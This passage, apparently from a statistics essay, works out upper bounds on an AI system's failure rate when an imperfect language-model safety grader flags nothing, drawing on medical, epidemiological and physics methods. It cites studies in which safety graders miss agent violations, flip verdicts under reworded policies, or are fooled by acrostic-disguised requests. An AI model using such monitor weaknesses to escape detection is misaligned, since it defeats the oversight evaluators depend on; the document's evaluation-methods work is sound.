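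*Claw-Eval* (2026) is the closest of these tests to an evaluator's real situation, because its failures were neither planted nor prompted. Across more than 2,000 runs by five models, rule-based checks found 27 safety violations. A language-model grader that had the full transcript, including every tool call, missed 12 of them. It missed the same 12 when it was also given the server's audit logs. The exact lower limit on its sensitivity is 0.35, so a bound from this grader could be almost three times the bound for a perfect grader.

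### Misses and false alarms

Only missed failures loosen a zero-flag bound, but false alarms affect which sensitivity measurements an evaluator can use. One small model in Mohammadi's experiment caught 99% of the planted faults but also flagged all 100 clean runs, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. Another grader saw only the customer's request and the final reply, which four of the six fault types left unchanged. It read the same text for those faults as for the clean run, yet it still flagged between 34% and 76% of them. In the clinical experiment, graders that saw only final answers flagged 56% of the correct runs.

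In METR's tests, the best graders caught 80–90% of the misbehaviour when METR allowed them to flag 5% of the benign runs. At that setting they would raise about 150 false flags in 3,000 outputs. A grader that flags nothing in 3,000 outputs therefore has to be much stricter, which usually lowers its sensitivity. METR writes that there is still much room for improvement where people can tolerate only very few false positives.

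The trade-off also shows up within a single grader. Qwen3Guard, one of the seven that Yang and colleagues tested, can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "disputed". Counting the disputed answers as flags raised its sensitivity from 45% to 60% and its false-positive rate from 7% to 15%. An evaluator therefore has to measure s at the threshold that the main run uses, because a threshold that flags more will overstate it.

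*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the most pessimistic of the audits, but it is harder to apply here. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, its graders were right only slightly more than half the time on average. Accuracy on a balanced set is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it doesn't determine sensitivity: a grader that flags everything and one that flags nothing both score 50%. The audit does show that changing the threshold would not fix one grader, JailJudge. On answers from one Llama model, its ability to separate harmful from harmless, measured across all thresholds, was between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing. These are difficult cases, though, because StrongREJECT had already flagged every answer.

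### Are the run's failures as easy to catch?

A measured sensitivity applies to a new run only if the grader catches the run's failures as often as it caught those in the validation set. This is the transport assumption, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* states as a requirement that the grader's error rates stay stable between calibration and test. Because s is a rate among failures only, the validation set can contain a much larger share of failures than the run does, but its failures have to resemble the run's. The exact limits don't account for a mismatch, and a larger validation set of the wrong kind doesn't fix one. The evaluator can't check the assumption against a zero-flag run because it has no known failures to compare, and some failures might escape any grader.

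In Mohammadi's results, sensitivity depended heavily on the mix of faults. The best language-model grader, which was told to check every step, caught 257 of the 300 planted faults, or 86%. It caught all 200 faults of the four types that left the reply unchanged and 48 of the 50 runs that stopped too early, but only 9 of the 50 invented promises. If a new system failed only by inventing promises, the grader's sensitivity would be about 18%, and the bound for 3,000 unflagged outputs would be 0.55% instead of 0.12%. Yang and colleagues found that two of their 21 ways of disguising a request, both based on acrostics, lowered the sensitivity of all seven graders. In Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent, the automated checks could catch a made-up statistic in a single reply but mostly missed errors that appeared only over several turns of the conversation.

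There is some reason to expect a validation set to overstate a grader's sensitivity to the failures that remain in a system. Developers use graders to find failures, then train or patch the system until those failures stop. The remaining failures will tend to be ones such graders miss, while a validation set of older or more blatant failures contains many they catch.

The grader has to stay the same too, including the wording of its instructions. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave language-model graders the same agent transcripts under a strict safety policy and a lenient one that covered the same risks. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, depending on the grader, and almost every change was from unsafe to safe. The graders were following their instructions, but an evaluator who measures sensitivity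 under a strict policy and later softens the wording to avoid false alarms no longer knows s.

Weng and colleagues tested graders on policy rewordings that three annotators had certified as equivalent. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy flipped up to 9.1% more verdicts than running the grader again. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such excess, though 59% of its verdicts changed when the policy went from strict to lenient. Weng and colleagues did not check which verdicts were right, so these figures don't measure missed failures. On 55 of 300 transcripts, one grader, Gemini-3-Flash, returned answers that the software couldn't read. If a pipeline counts such answers as passes, a validation test that discards them will overstate s.

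### When the human labels are wrong

Unless the failures were planted, the validation set also depends on people recognising failures, and people often disagree. When ScopeBench compared its grader with human judgement, five annotators were unanimous on only 68 of 100 agent runs. The grader matched them on 67 of those, and most of its false positives were on runs where the annotators disagreed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers rechecked 90 labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.

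Labelling errors can bias the measured sensitivity in either direction. If people mislabel a fine output as a failure in the validation set, the grader will probably pass it, which lowers the measured sensitivity and makes the bound too cautious. Overlooking a real failure is more dangerous. That failure never enters the set, so if the grader would also have missed it, the measured sensitivity is too high and the bound is too low.

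The same problem arises when medical researchers compare a new test with an older, imperfect one. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, reanalysed the trial data for a widely used rapid COVID-19 test. The rapid test missed 15.4% of the infections that laboratory PCR tests detected, but PCR misses some infections too. Assuming that PCR catches 90% of infections and gives no false positives, Obradović estimated that the rapid test's true miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%. The rate is 23.9% if the rapid test misses every infection that PCR misses, because its true sensitivity is then 0.846 × 0.9, or 76.1%.

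The same multiplication applies to the grader. Suppose the reviewers who assembled the 50 known failures recognise 90% of real failures, and the grader catches none of the rest. Its sensitivity is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the exact lower limit falls from 0.78 to 0.70. If the reviewers' misses are unrelated to the grader's, the original figures still apply.

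## How can an estimated sensitivity still give a guaranteed bound?

The 0.111% bound for the running example is a plug-in bound, because it uses the estimated sensitivity of 0.9 as if it were exact. It accounts for sampling error in the 3,000 outputs but not in the 50 known failures used to estimate the sensitivity.

The validation result gave an exact lower limit of 0.78 on the grader's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is 0.78, the correct bound is 0.128%. At that sensitivity, a system with a failure rate slightly above 0.111% would produce no flags in 7.5% of runs, instead of the 5% the evaluator meant to allow.

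The plug-in bound does much worse when the grader catches very little. Suppose it had caught only 1 of the 50 known failures, giving a plug-in bound of 5.0%. If the true sensitivity is 0.6% and the system fails 5% of the time, the grader has a 26% chance of catching at least one known failure and a 41% chance of flagging nothing in the run. Both happen 10.6% of the time, and the plug-in bound is then too low.

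A guaranteed bound is too low in at most 5% of uses, whatever the true failure rate and sensitivity. A "use" means drawing a validation set, grading it, and then grading a run. The evaluator can get such a bound in several ways, all of which assume that the validation failures are as easy to catch as the run's.

### Splitting the allowed error

The most transparent method gives each of the two uncertain quantities its own share of the allowed 5%. For the running example it takes three steps:

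1. Spend 2.5% on the flag rate. With no flags in 3,000 outputs, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/3000), or 0.123%.
2. Spend the other 2.5% on sensitivity. With 45 catches out of 50, the lower limit is 0.782.
3. Divide the first limit by the second, which gives 0.157%.

If the true flag rate is below its upper limit and the true sensitivity is above its lower limit, the failure rate must be below 0.157%. The bound can therefore be wrong only if at least one limit is wrong. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the bound is wrong at most 5% of the time.

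An even split is rarely the best one. If the evaluator allots an error probability of 4.5% to the flag rate and 0.5% to sensitivity, the flag-rate limit falls 16%, from 0.123% to 0.103%, while the sensitivity limit falls only 5%, from 0.782 to 0.742. The bound falls to 0.139%, and no other split does noticeably better in this example. The evaluator has to choose the split before seeing the results, because someone who tries several splits and reports the lowest bound may be wrong more than 5% of the time.

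A well-chosen split still leaves some of the 5% allowance unused. Suppose a system fails slightly more often than 0.157%. With the even split, the evaluator reports a bound below the true rate only if the run has no flags and the grader catches at least 45 of the 50 known failures. Whatever the grader's sensitivity, the probability of both is at most 1.1%, well below the permitted 5%. This happens because when the limit on one quantity is wrong, the limit on the other is often loose enough to keep the final bound correct.

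### Testing both results together

Test inversion avoids this waste by treating the run and the validation set as a single result. For each candidate failure rate, the evaluator calculates how likely a result at least as extreme as the observed one would be if that rate were true. If the probability is 5% or less, the evaluator excludes the candidate. The upper bound is the highest failure rate not excluded. The perfect-grader bound of 0.0998% is the simplest case, where the calculation needs only the probability of no flags.

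With an imperfect grader, the probability of a result also depends on the unknown sensitivity. The sensitivity is what statisticians call a nuisance parameter, a quantity that affects the data but is not what they want to know. Climate scientists face the same difficulty when they estimate how much human influence has changed the odds of extreme weather, which is a ratio of two probabilities. The failure rate is also a ratio, the flag rate divided by the sensitivity. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) lists three steps for finding an exact limit on such a ratio: decide which results count as more extreme, calculate their probability despite the nuisance parameter, and search for the limit. Exact methods assume the worst case for the nuisance parameter, so they exclude a candidate failure rate only if the result would be improbable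 at every possible sensitivity.

The bound depends heavily on which results count as more extreme. In 1957 the statistician Robert Buehler studied limits on the product of two small probabilities. Many sets of limits were reasonable, but he showed that only one gives the shortest intervals once a set of inequalities among the limits is fixed. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, gives a short modern proof for any ranking of the possible results. The evaluator has to fix the ranking before any computation, as Li does.

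A natural ranking for the grader puts runs with fewer flags first and, among runs with equally many flags, puts more catches first. The results at least as extreme as the observed one are then those with no flags and at least 45 catches. Their probability is

(1 − θs)^3000 × P(at least 45 catches out of 50, given s).

A lower sensitivity makes a run without flags more likely but 45 catches less likely. The table shows both effects for a failure rate of 0.104%.

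| True sensitivity | Chance of no flags | Chance of at least 45 catches | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 6.0% | 62% | 3.7% |
| 0.95 | 5.2% | 96% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 100% | 4.4% |

In the worst case, the sensitivity is about 0.95 and the joint probability reaches 5% at a failure rate of 0.104%. This failure rate is the bound, which is lower than the plug-in bound of 0.111%.

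The search over sensitivities has to be complete. An evaluator who tried only the estimate, 0.9, would get a bound of 0.093%. At a true sensitivity of 0.95, the joint probability for that failure rate is 6.8%, so the guarantee would be lost. Li gives a similar warning about machines with two parts that must both work. When six tests of one part and eight of the other all succeed, the correct 90% lower limit on the machine's reliability is 0.681. An incomplete search could stop at 0.7225, and reporting that figure would give coverage of at most 88.7% in one of Li's cases. With a single unknown sensitivity the search is easy, since the evaluator can calculate the probability on a fine grid from 0 to 1.

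### Why a bound below the plug-in figure can still be guaranteed

The guarantee holds even though, surprisingly, allowing for uncertainty about the sensitivity lowers the bound. For any system with true failure rate θ, more catches in a run without flags give a lower bound, so some smallest number of catches puts the bound below θ. The bound is too low only if the run has no flags and the grader catches at least that many. The evaluator excluded θ at that number of catches because this combination has a probability of at most 5% at every sensitivity, including the true one, so the bound is too low at most 5% of the time.

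The plug-in calculation requires the probability of no flags to be 5% by itself. Test inversion multiplies that probability by the probability of a validation result at least as good as the observed one, which is below 1, so it excludes more failure rates. But with this ranking, a single flag in the 3,000 outputs would raise the bound to 100%. Every run without flags ranks as more extreme than a run with one flag, and a grader with zero sensitivity never flags anything. At that sensitivity, a result at least as extreme as one flag is certain whatever the failure rate, so the evaluator can't exclude any rate.

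After 45 catches out of 50, a sensitivity of zero is implausible, so the evaluator can leave such values out of the search. The evaluator first calculates a lower limit on sensitivity that is wrong only 0.1% of the time, which here is 0.707. They then search for the worst case only above that limit and add 0.1% to the resulting probability to account for the chance that the limit is wrong. With no flags the bound is still 0.104%, and with one flag it is now 0.17%.

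This shortcut also shows why the bound is lower than the split-error bound. If the evaluator ranked results by flags alone, the worst case would be the lowest sensitivity still allowed, 0.707, and the bound would be 0.142%. This equals the split-error bound with 4.9% of the error probability assigned to the flag rate and 0.1% to sensitivity. The rest of the reduction, from 0.142% to 0.104%, comes from using the number of catches to break ties between runs with no flags.

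### What the lower figure is worth

Li's theorem implies that no bound that follows the same ranking and keeps the same guarantee can be lower than 0.104%. A 2010 *Letter to the Editor* in the *Annals of Statistics* adds that Buehler's limits are exact and relatively easy to compute. However, they usually either lose some efficiency in large samples or fail to nest, meaning that a higher confidence level does not always give a wider interval.

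A more basic objection for a grader appears when the size of the validation set changes. The table gives bounds for 3,000 outputs and no flags, and its third column uses an even split.

| Known failures caught | Plug-in | Split-error | Test inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.100% | 0.42% | 0.100% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.111% | 0.22% | 0.102% |
| 45 of 50 | 0.111% | 0.157% | 0.104% |
| 90 of 100 | 0.111% | 0.149% | 0.105% |
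| 450 of 500 | 0.111% | 0.141% | 0.107% |

The split-error bound falls as the validation set grows, as expected when the evaluator knows more about the grader, but the test-inversion bound rises. For example, test inversion gives a smaller upper bound when the grader caught 9 of 10 failures in validation than when it caught 450 of 500. If the grader caught three out of three, the bound is the same as for a grader known to be perfect.

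All these figures carry the 95% guarantee. Catching three out of three is weak evidence about the grader, but a grader with a sensitivity of 0.5 would catch all three only one time in eight, and the calculation uses that low probability to help rule out high failure rates. Li's example of the two-part machine works the same way. The limit of 0.681 is exactly what six successful tests of the first part would give if the second part could never fail. Splitting the error between the two parts gives 0.417.

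The guarantee also depends on drawing a fresh validation set for every use, but evaluators usually validate a grader once and then run it on many systems. A grader with a true sensitivity of 0.8 has a 4.8% chance of catching at least 45 of 50 failures in validation. If it does, all the evaluator's later bounds depend on that same lucky result. A system that fails slightly more often than 0.104% of the time would then produce no flags in 8.2% of runs, and each of those runs would give a bound that is too low.

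The split-error bound is much more reliable when a grader is reused. The limit on sensitivity has a 97.5% chance of being right, and if it is right, each later bound is too low in at most 2.5% of runs. With a true sensitivity of 0.8 and 45 catches out of 50, the limit of 0.782 is still correct, and a system with a failure rate just above 0.157% would produce no flags in 2.3% of runs. An evaluator who uses a grader for more than one test therefore has a good reason to accept the higher bound of 0.157%. The 0.104% bound is valid, but it poorly reflects the evidence that 45 catches out of 50 provide about the grader.

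### What happened with antibody surveys

Epidemiologists argued about these methods in 2020, over a survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. Researchers found 50 positive tests among about 3,300 people and concluded that infections were more than fifty times the official count. Critics questioned whether the reported confidence intervals properly accounted for uncertainty in the test's false-positive rate.

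In *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021) simulated the survey 100,000 times, using the sample sizes and estimated rates from the first version of the study. In that version, the test had caught 103 of 122 known infections and wrongly flagged 2 of 401 uninfected samples. They counted how often each kind of 95% interval contained the true prevalence.

The standard methods covered the true value too rarely. The Wald interval, which is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, covered it 90.4% of the time. The bootstrap, which redraws the data many times at the observed rates and takes the interval from the spread of the results, covered it 89.5% of the time. Coverage was below 90% in most of the similar settings that DiCiccio and colleagues tried, and it dropped sharply when they reduced the number of uninfected people sampled or the share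 of positive tests.

They also tried a method called projection, which extends the split-error bound from two unknowns to three. It puts a separate exact interval around the positive rate, the false-positive rate and the sensitivity, then finds the lowest and highest prevalence compatible with all three intervals. Its coverage rounded to 100.0%, and its intervals were on average 46% longer than the Wald intervals.

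Test inversion came in two versions. The approximate version sets the nuisance parameters to the values that best fit the data at each candidate prevalence. It has no coverage guarantee, but its coverage was close to 95% and its intervals were about as long as the Wald intervals. The guaranteed version searches for the worst case, leaving out implausible values. It covered the true value at least 99.8% of the time, but its intervals were 40% to 53% longer than Wald's, so it gained little over projection. DiCiccio and colleagues rank results by a weighted combination of the three positive rates and require good behaviour at both ends of the interval. The large gain from breaking ties in the zero-flag example does not carry over to their problem.

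*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity and Sensitivity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) develops a similar exact method. Eran Bendavid, the first author of the Santa Clara survey, is a coauthor. The method starts with a 99.9% interval for each of the three rates. For every candidate prevalence, it simulates the survey over a grid of rate combinations that would produce that prevalence, and records how often each combination gives a result at least as extreme as the real one. It keeps the candidate if the highest of these probabilities is at least 4.7%. The threshold is 0.3 percentage points below 5% to allow for the chance that one of the three starting intervals is wrong.

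On a slightly different set of validation data, the bootstrap interval for Santa Clara ran from 0.00% to 1.93%. The exact interval was wider than the approximate ones and also included zero. Cai and colleagues concluded that 371 known negative samples were too few to support strong claims about the lower end of the prevalence.

DiCiccio and colleagues explain why the standard methods fail. Wald intervals treat the count of positives as normally distributed, but its distribution is far from normal when the chance of a positive is close to zero. In the extreme case, where a run has no flags, the Wald interval has zero width. The bootstrap interval does too, because redrawing from 3,000 unflagged outputs gives no flags every time.

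The methods built on test inversion still work. The approximate version, which ranks results by the estimated failure rate, gives a bound of 0.112% for the running example, almost the same as the plug-in bound. Cai and colleagues' statistic needs more care because, with no flags and no false positives in the validation data, the estimate and its standard error are both zero. The statistic is then infinite however many known failures the grader caught. If the evaluator treats all such results as tied, their method gives a bound of about 0.15%, in the same range as the split-error figures.

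### A test designed for language-model graders

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to certify that an AI system's failure rate is below a chosen tolerance T, using a small set of outputs labelled by people and a large set judged only by a language-model grader. The evaluator estimates the grader's sensitivity s and false-positive rate f from the small set. If the system failed at exactly the tolerance, the grader would flag a share f + (s − f)T of outputs. The evaluator certifies the system if the observed flag rate is at least 1.645 standard deviations below that share, for a 5% chance of error.

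The variance behind that standard deviation has three parts. The first covers luck in the large set, the second covers the estimate of sensitivity, and the third covers the estimate of the false-positive rate. With no false positives the third part is zero, and the variance is approximately

sT/n + T²s(1 − s)/m,

where m is the number of known failures.

Suppose first that the evaluator knows s exactly, so the second part also disappears. With no flags, the evaluator certifies the system when sT > 1.645 × √(sT/n), which simplifies to nsT > 2.71, where nsT is the expected number of flags when the failure rate is T. The exact condition, (1 − sT)^n ≤ 5%, requires nsT to be at least 3.00. A system that produces 2.71 flags on average will produce none 6.7% of the time, so the test's real error rate is a third higher than the intended 5%.

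The sensitivity term in the variance does little to correct this. In the running example, where the grader caught 45 out of 50, it raises the lowest tolerance the evaluator can certify from 0.100% to 0.101%. That is still below the plug-in bound of 0.111%, which makes no allowance for uncertainty about the grader. If the grader had caught 10 out of 10, the estimated sensitivity would be 1 and s(1 − s) would be zero. The evaluator would then add nothing for uncertainty, even though ten catches out of ten are consistent with a sensitivity as low as 0.69. The test would certify a tolerance of 0.090%, below the 0.100% that a perfect grader would justify. If the sensitivity were 0.69, a system with a failure rate of exactly 0.090% would produce no flags, and so pass, in 15% of runs.

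These errors come out smaller if the evaluator also accounts for random variation in the validation set, as in test inversion. The worst-case error is then about 5.5% for the tolerance certified after 45 catches out of 50, and 6.7% for the one certified after 10 out of 10. But this calculation has the same weakness as before if the evaluator keeps using one lucky validation set.

Feng and colleagues prove that their method's error rate is at most 5% plus a remainder, which is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee they describe. The remainder shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of each sample size, multiplied by a constant they don't specify. With 10 known failures, one over the square root is 0.32, and with 50 it is 0.14, so the remainder could easily be larger than 5%. The 3,000 graded outputs seem to contribute only 0.02, but for rare failures the quality of the normal approximation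 depends on the expected number of flags, which is about three here.

They acknowledge most of this. They list as a limitation that the normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare or the validation set is extremely small, such as one with fewer than five labelled examples. They suggest exact Clopper-Pearson limits as a future improvement, and the split-error bound already uses those. The case of 10 out of 10 shows that the problem also occurs with larger sets.

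The experiments were in a different range. The simulations used a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 graded outputs, and the error rate stayed close to 5%. The error rate was also controlled on two collections of toxic comments and one of unsafe answers. At a tolerance of 25%, a grader flags thousands of outputs, and the normal distribution approximates such counts well.

In one of their worked examples, the test wrongly certified a classifier of offensive comments. The classifier was wrong 41% of the time, and the tolerance was 30%. From 25 labelled comments, they estimated that the grader caught every error but also flagged 53% of the correct classifications. On those estimates, a classifier with a 30% error rate should have had 67% of its outputs flagged. The grader flagged only 45%, so the classifier passed. That rate looked low because they had overestimated the grader's false-positive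 rate.

Feng and colleagues also take their small set at random from the outputs, which seldom works when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 100 labelled outputs contain no failures about 90% of the time, and the sensitivity estimate is then undefined (zero divided by zero).

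## What does a Bayesian analysis with a prior on sensitivity give?

The guaranteed bounds for the running example range from 0.104% to 0.157%, and each guarantee is about how often the procedure errs over many uses. A Bayesian analysis lets the evaluator say that, given this run, there is a 95% chance that this system's failure rate is below the limit. This requires the evaluator to supply two priors, one for the failure rate and one for the grader's sensitivity.

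### From the priors to the bound

The evaluator can start with a uniform prior on the sensitivity s, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and then update on the 45 catches and 5 misses in the validation set. The uniform distribution is Beta(1, 1), where Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to s^(a − 1)(1 − s)^(b − 1) and a mean of a/(a + b). Each catch adds one to a and each miss adds one to b, so the updated distribution is Beta(46, 6), with a mean of 0.885. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) build their prior for a diagnostic test this way in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*.

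The usual prior for the failure rate is flat as well. Bayes' theorem then multiplies the prior for each θ by the probability of the data. For a known sensitivity that probability is (1 − θs)^n. Since s is uncertain, the evaluator averages over its prior:

p(θ | no flags) ∝ p(θ) × ∫ (1 − θs)^n p(s) ds.

It helps to look first at what the clean run does to s. Averaged over all failure rates, the chance that a grader of sensitivity s flags nothing is

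∫ (1 − θs)^n dθ = [1 − (1 − s)^(n + 1)] / [s(n + 1)], with θ running from 0 to 1.

For n = 3,000 the numerator is almost 1 unless s is tiny, so the chance of a clean run is proportional to 1/s. A grader with half the sensitivity is twice as likely to produce a clean run, so a clean run is evidence that the grader is weak. Multiplying the density of Beta(46, 6) by 1/s lowers its first parameter by one, giving Beta(45, 6). This has the same effect as removing one of the 45 catches, and it lowers the mean sensitivity from 0.885 to 0.882.

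The posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds some value t is the average of (1 − ts)^(n + 1) over s ~ Beta(45, 6). It falls to 5% at t = 0.114%, which is the Bayesian 95% upper bound.

That is barely above the plug-in bound, which is 0.1109% to four decimal places. Replacing the sensitivity estimate of 0.9 with the mean of Beta(46, 6) raises the bound to 0.1128%, because the uniform prior pulls the mean slightly towards one half. Averaging over the spread of Beta(46, 6) raises it to 0.1133%, and the lost catch raises it to 0.1135%.

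The same calculation for other validation sets, with 3,000 outputs and no flags, gives these bounds:

| Known failures caught | Plug-in | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.100% | 0.155% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.111% | 0.126% |
| 45 of 50 | 0.111% | 0.114% |
| 90 of 100 | 0.111% | 0.112% |
| 450 of 500 | 0.111% | 0.111% |

The Bayesian bound falls as knowledge of the grader improves, whereas the test-inversion bound rose as the validation set grew. Particle physicists consider it a basic requirement that more knowledge should lower a bound. In *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* (2004), Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues point out that an experimenter could otherwise sometimes get a lower bound by pretending to know less. The Bayesian bound also behaves sensibly when the grader is very poor. If the grader had caught only 1 of the 50 known failures, the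 plug-in bound would be 5.0% and the Bayesian bound about 24%.

### False positives drop out

An assumed false-positive rate f lowered the earlier bound, so a worse grader could appear to give stronger evidence. The Bayesian calculation removes most of this effect. The probability of no flags, (1 − f − θ(s − f))^n, equals (1 − f)^n multiplied by a term in θ:

(1 − f)^n × (1 − θ(s − f)/(1 − f))^n.

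The first factor is the same for every failure rate, so it cancels when the evaluator rescales the posterior to add up to one. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05%, the earlier formula gave 0.055%, but the Bayesian bound is 0.111%, the same as for f = 0. Heinrich and colleagues explain the physics version, in which false positives are background events. If the detector recorded nothing, the experimenter knows that no background events occurred, so how many might have occurred doesn't matter.

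The drawback is that an evaluator can't tell from the Bayesian bound when the inputs contradict each other. With a measured f of 1%, the earlier formula gave a negative bound, but the Bayesian bound is still 0.111%. *Seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies in South Korea* (2021) used a Bayesian method, with priors from a clinical evaluation of the test, to avoid the related problem that frequentist methods can return an empty confidence set. Flor and colleagues, by contrast, cite the view that impossible results after a correction can be a sign of poor prior information. They suggest that analysts may do better not to correct until they know whether the test's stated accuracy applies. An evaluator who uses the Bayesian bound therefore still needs the separate check on the measured false-positive rate.

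### Zero events in a particle detector

Particle physicists do this calculation when they search for a rare process and find nothing. Their detector records only a fraction of the events, called its efficiency, which they estimate in a separate calibration. In 1992 Robert Cousins and Virgil Highland proposed accounting for the uncertainty in this estimate by averaging the probability of seeing zero events over the possible efficiencies.

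Let R be the rate of the process and S the expected number of recorded events per unit of rate, so that the probability of zero events is e^(−RS). For the grader, R is the failure rate and S is ns. If S has a relative error σ, its average is approximately

e^(−RS) × (1 + (RS)²σ²/2).

Setting this to 10%, for a 90% limit, gives

R = 2.30 × (1 + 2.30σ²/2) / S.

The 2.30 is the 90% counterpart of the 3.00 in the rule of three. Because σ is squared, small errors in the efficiency barely change the limit. A 10% error raises it from 2.303 to 2.33, a little over 1%. In the running example, the relative error in the sensitivity is about 5%, which raises the bound by 0.4% under the 95% version of the formula.

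Heinrich and colleagues do the full Bayesian calculation for the same case and get 2.353, compared with Cousins and Highland's 2.33. The lost catch again explains the difference. Cousins and Highland average over the efficiency prior without updating it, while the full calculation also updates it to reflect that no events were seen. Heinrich and colleagues' 10% error corresponds to a calibration that counted 99 events. With no events in the main search, the posterior chance that the rate exceeds R is (100/(100 + R))^99. Averaging alone would give the same expression with an exponent of 100.

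In his workshop slides *Upper Limits and Priors*, Linnemann (2000) says that a 30% error in the efficiency raises the limit by 20–30%, and that this increase grows faster than quadratically with the error. He advises keeping the error under 30%. He also questions whether a 20% difference between methods is worth fighting over.

### How often the Bayesian limit is right

A Bayesian bound has no guaranteed coverage over repeated use, but its coverage can be calculated. Heinrich and colleagues calculated it for 90% limits with an expected background of three events. With a flat prior on the rate and a calibration error of 10% or 20%, the limits were correct more than 90% of the time at every rate they plotted, and almost always when the expected number of recorded events was about one or fewer. They call this "modest overcoverage".

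The running example behaves similarly. If the true sensitivity is 0.95 and the system fails slightly more than 0.114% of the time, the evaluator reports a bound that is too low 3.8% of the time. Reusing a validation set is still a weakness. If a grader with a true sensitivity of 0.8 once caught 45 of the validation failures by luck, a system failing just above 0.114% of the time would produce no flags in 6.5% of later runs. That is better than the 8.2% for test inversion but worse than the 2.3% for the split-error bound.

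Coverage depends as much on the prior for the failure rate as on the prior for sensitivity. A common alternative to the flat prior is proportional to 1/√θ, which gives more weight to low rates. With it, Heinrich and colleagues' minimum coverage fell to about 87%. The effect is largest when there are no events. Linnemann finds that switching from the flat prior to 1/√θ lowers a 95% limit by 36% for zero events, but by only 6% for ten. For a grader with a known sensitivity of 0.9, the same switch lowers the bound from 0.111% to 0.071%. A system with a failure rate just above 0.071% would produce a clean run 15% of the time, three times the stated 5% error rate.

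A prior proportional to 1/θ is even worse. It puts so much weight near zero that the upper limit is zero whenever background is possible. Heinrich and colleagues call this "a disaster", since the coverage is zero for any real signal. More generally, a prior that favours low rates has the same effect as having already seen clean outputs. Linnemann shows that one such prior halves the limit for zero events, exactly as if a second experiment of equal size had also found nothing.

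If the evaluator's systems and graders came from the two priors, the Bayesian bounds would be right in exactly 95% of cases overall. Heinrich and colleagues prove this but play it down, because with a flat prior very high failure rates dominate the average. Under the same condition, 95% of the systems that produced a clean run would have failure rates below the bound, which is a stronger result. Most readers want this from a 95% bound, but a frequentist guarantee doesn't provide it. However, the result holds only if the priors match the real mix of systems.

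The same property helps to explain a favourable result from Flor and colleagues. They simulated nearly a million surveys with imperfect tests and found that the Bayesian interval covered the true prevalence about 95% of the time, while four traditional intervals covered it far less often. But they drew the true prevalence uniformly from 0 to 100%, which is the prior their analysis assumed, and drew every sensitivity from the range 0.6 to 1, so the simulation included few rare events or poor tests.

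Nobody seems to have settled the coverage of the Cousins–Highland limits in those years. Linnemann reported in his slides that the limits fail when the efficiency is low. He withdrew the finding in notes added in 2003, because he had misread the plot and his colleagues had implemented the method incorrectly.

### When the prior decides the answer

With 45 catches out of 50, the choice among vague priors for sensitivity makes little difference. Starting from Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common default, lowers the bound from 0.114% to 0.113%. Without a validation set, the bound depends heavily on which prior is chosen.

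Suppose the evaluator has no known failures and gives both the failure rate and the sensitivity a uniform prior. The probability of a clean run depends only on the product θs, and averaging over s gives

∫ (1 − θs)^n ds = [1 − (1 − θ)^(n + 1)] / [θ(n + 1)], with s running from 0 to 1.

Adding this up over all values of θ gives H(n + 1)/(n + 1), where H(n + 1) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1). For any t well above 1/n, the posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds t is therefore about

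ln(1/t) / H(n + 1).

For n = 3,000, H(n + 1) is 8.58. The probability that the failure rate exceeds t is 5% when ln(1/t) = 0.43, so the 95% upper bound is 65%. The uniform prior on the failure rate put the bound at 95% before the run, so 3,000 unflagged outputs lowered it by 30 percentage points. With 30,000 unflagged outputs the bound would be 58%, and with three million it would be 46%.

The formula is symmetric in θ and s, so both have the same posterior, with a median of 1.4%. An evaluator who started with no opinion about the grader now believes there is a 50% chance that it catches fewer than 1.4% of failures, only because it flagged nothing.

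Sensitivities close to zero cause the trouble, because there the run can't exclude any failure rate. The problem is easier to see in physics, where a rate can be arbitrarily large. Heinrich and colleagues show that with a flat prior on the rate, the limit is infinite whenever the efficiency prior keeps a positive density at zero. Linnemann states the rule: "Can't set limit if possibility of no sensitivity". He warns in particular against a bell curve cut off at zero, which many physicists used for an efficiency such as 1.0 ± 0.3. A program will still produce a limit from it, but the number depends on where the program stops integrating. Distributions whose density falls to zero at zero efficiency, such as the lognormal, give stable limits that differ little from one another.

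A failure rate cannot exceed 100%, so the grader's bound is always finite, which hides the problem. The 65% bound comes partly from this cap, which takes the place of the program's stopping point. This table gives the bound for 3,000 clean outputs under several sensitivity priors, with a flat prior on the failure rate.

| Prior on sensitivity | Density at zero | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | infinite | 90% |
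| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 | 65% |
| Beta(1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 61% |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.147% |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0 | 0.115% |
| Beta(46, 6), from 45 catches out of 50 | 0 | 0.114% |

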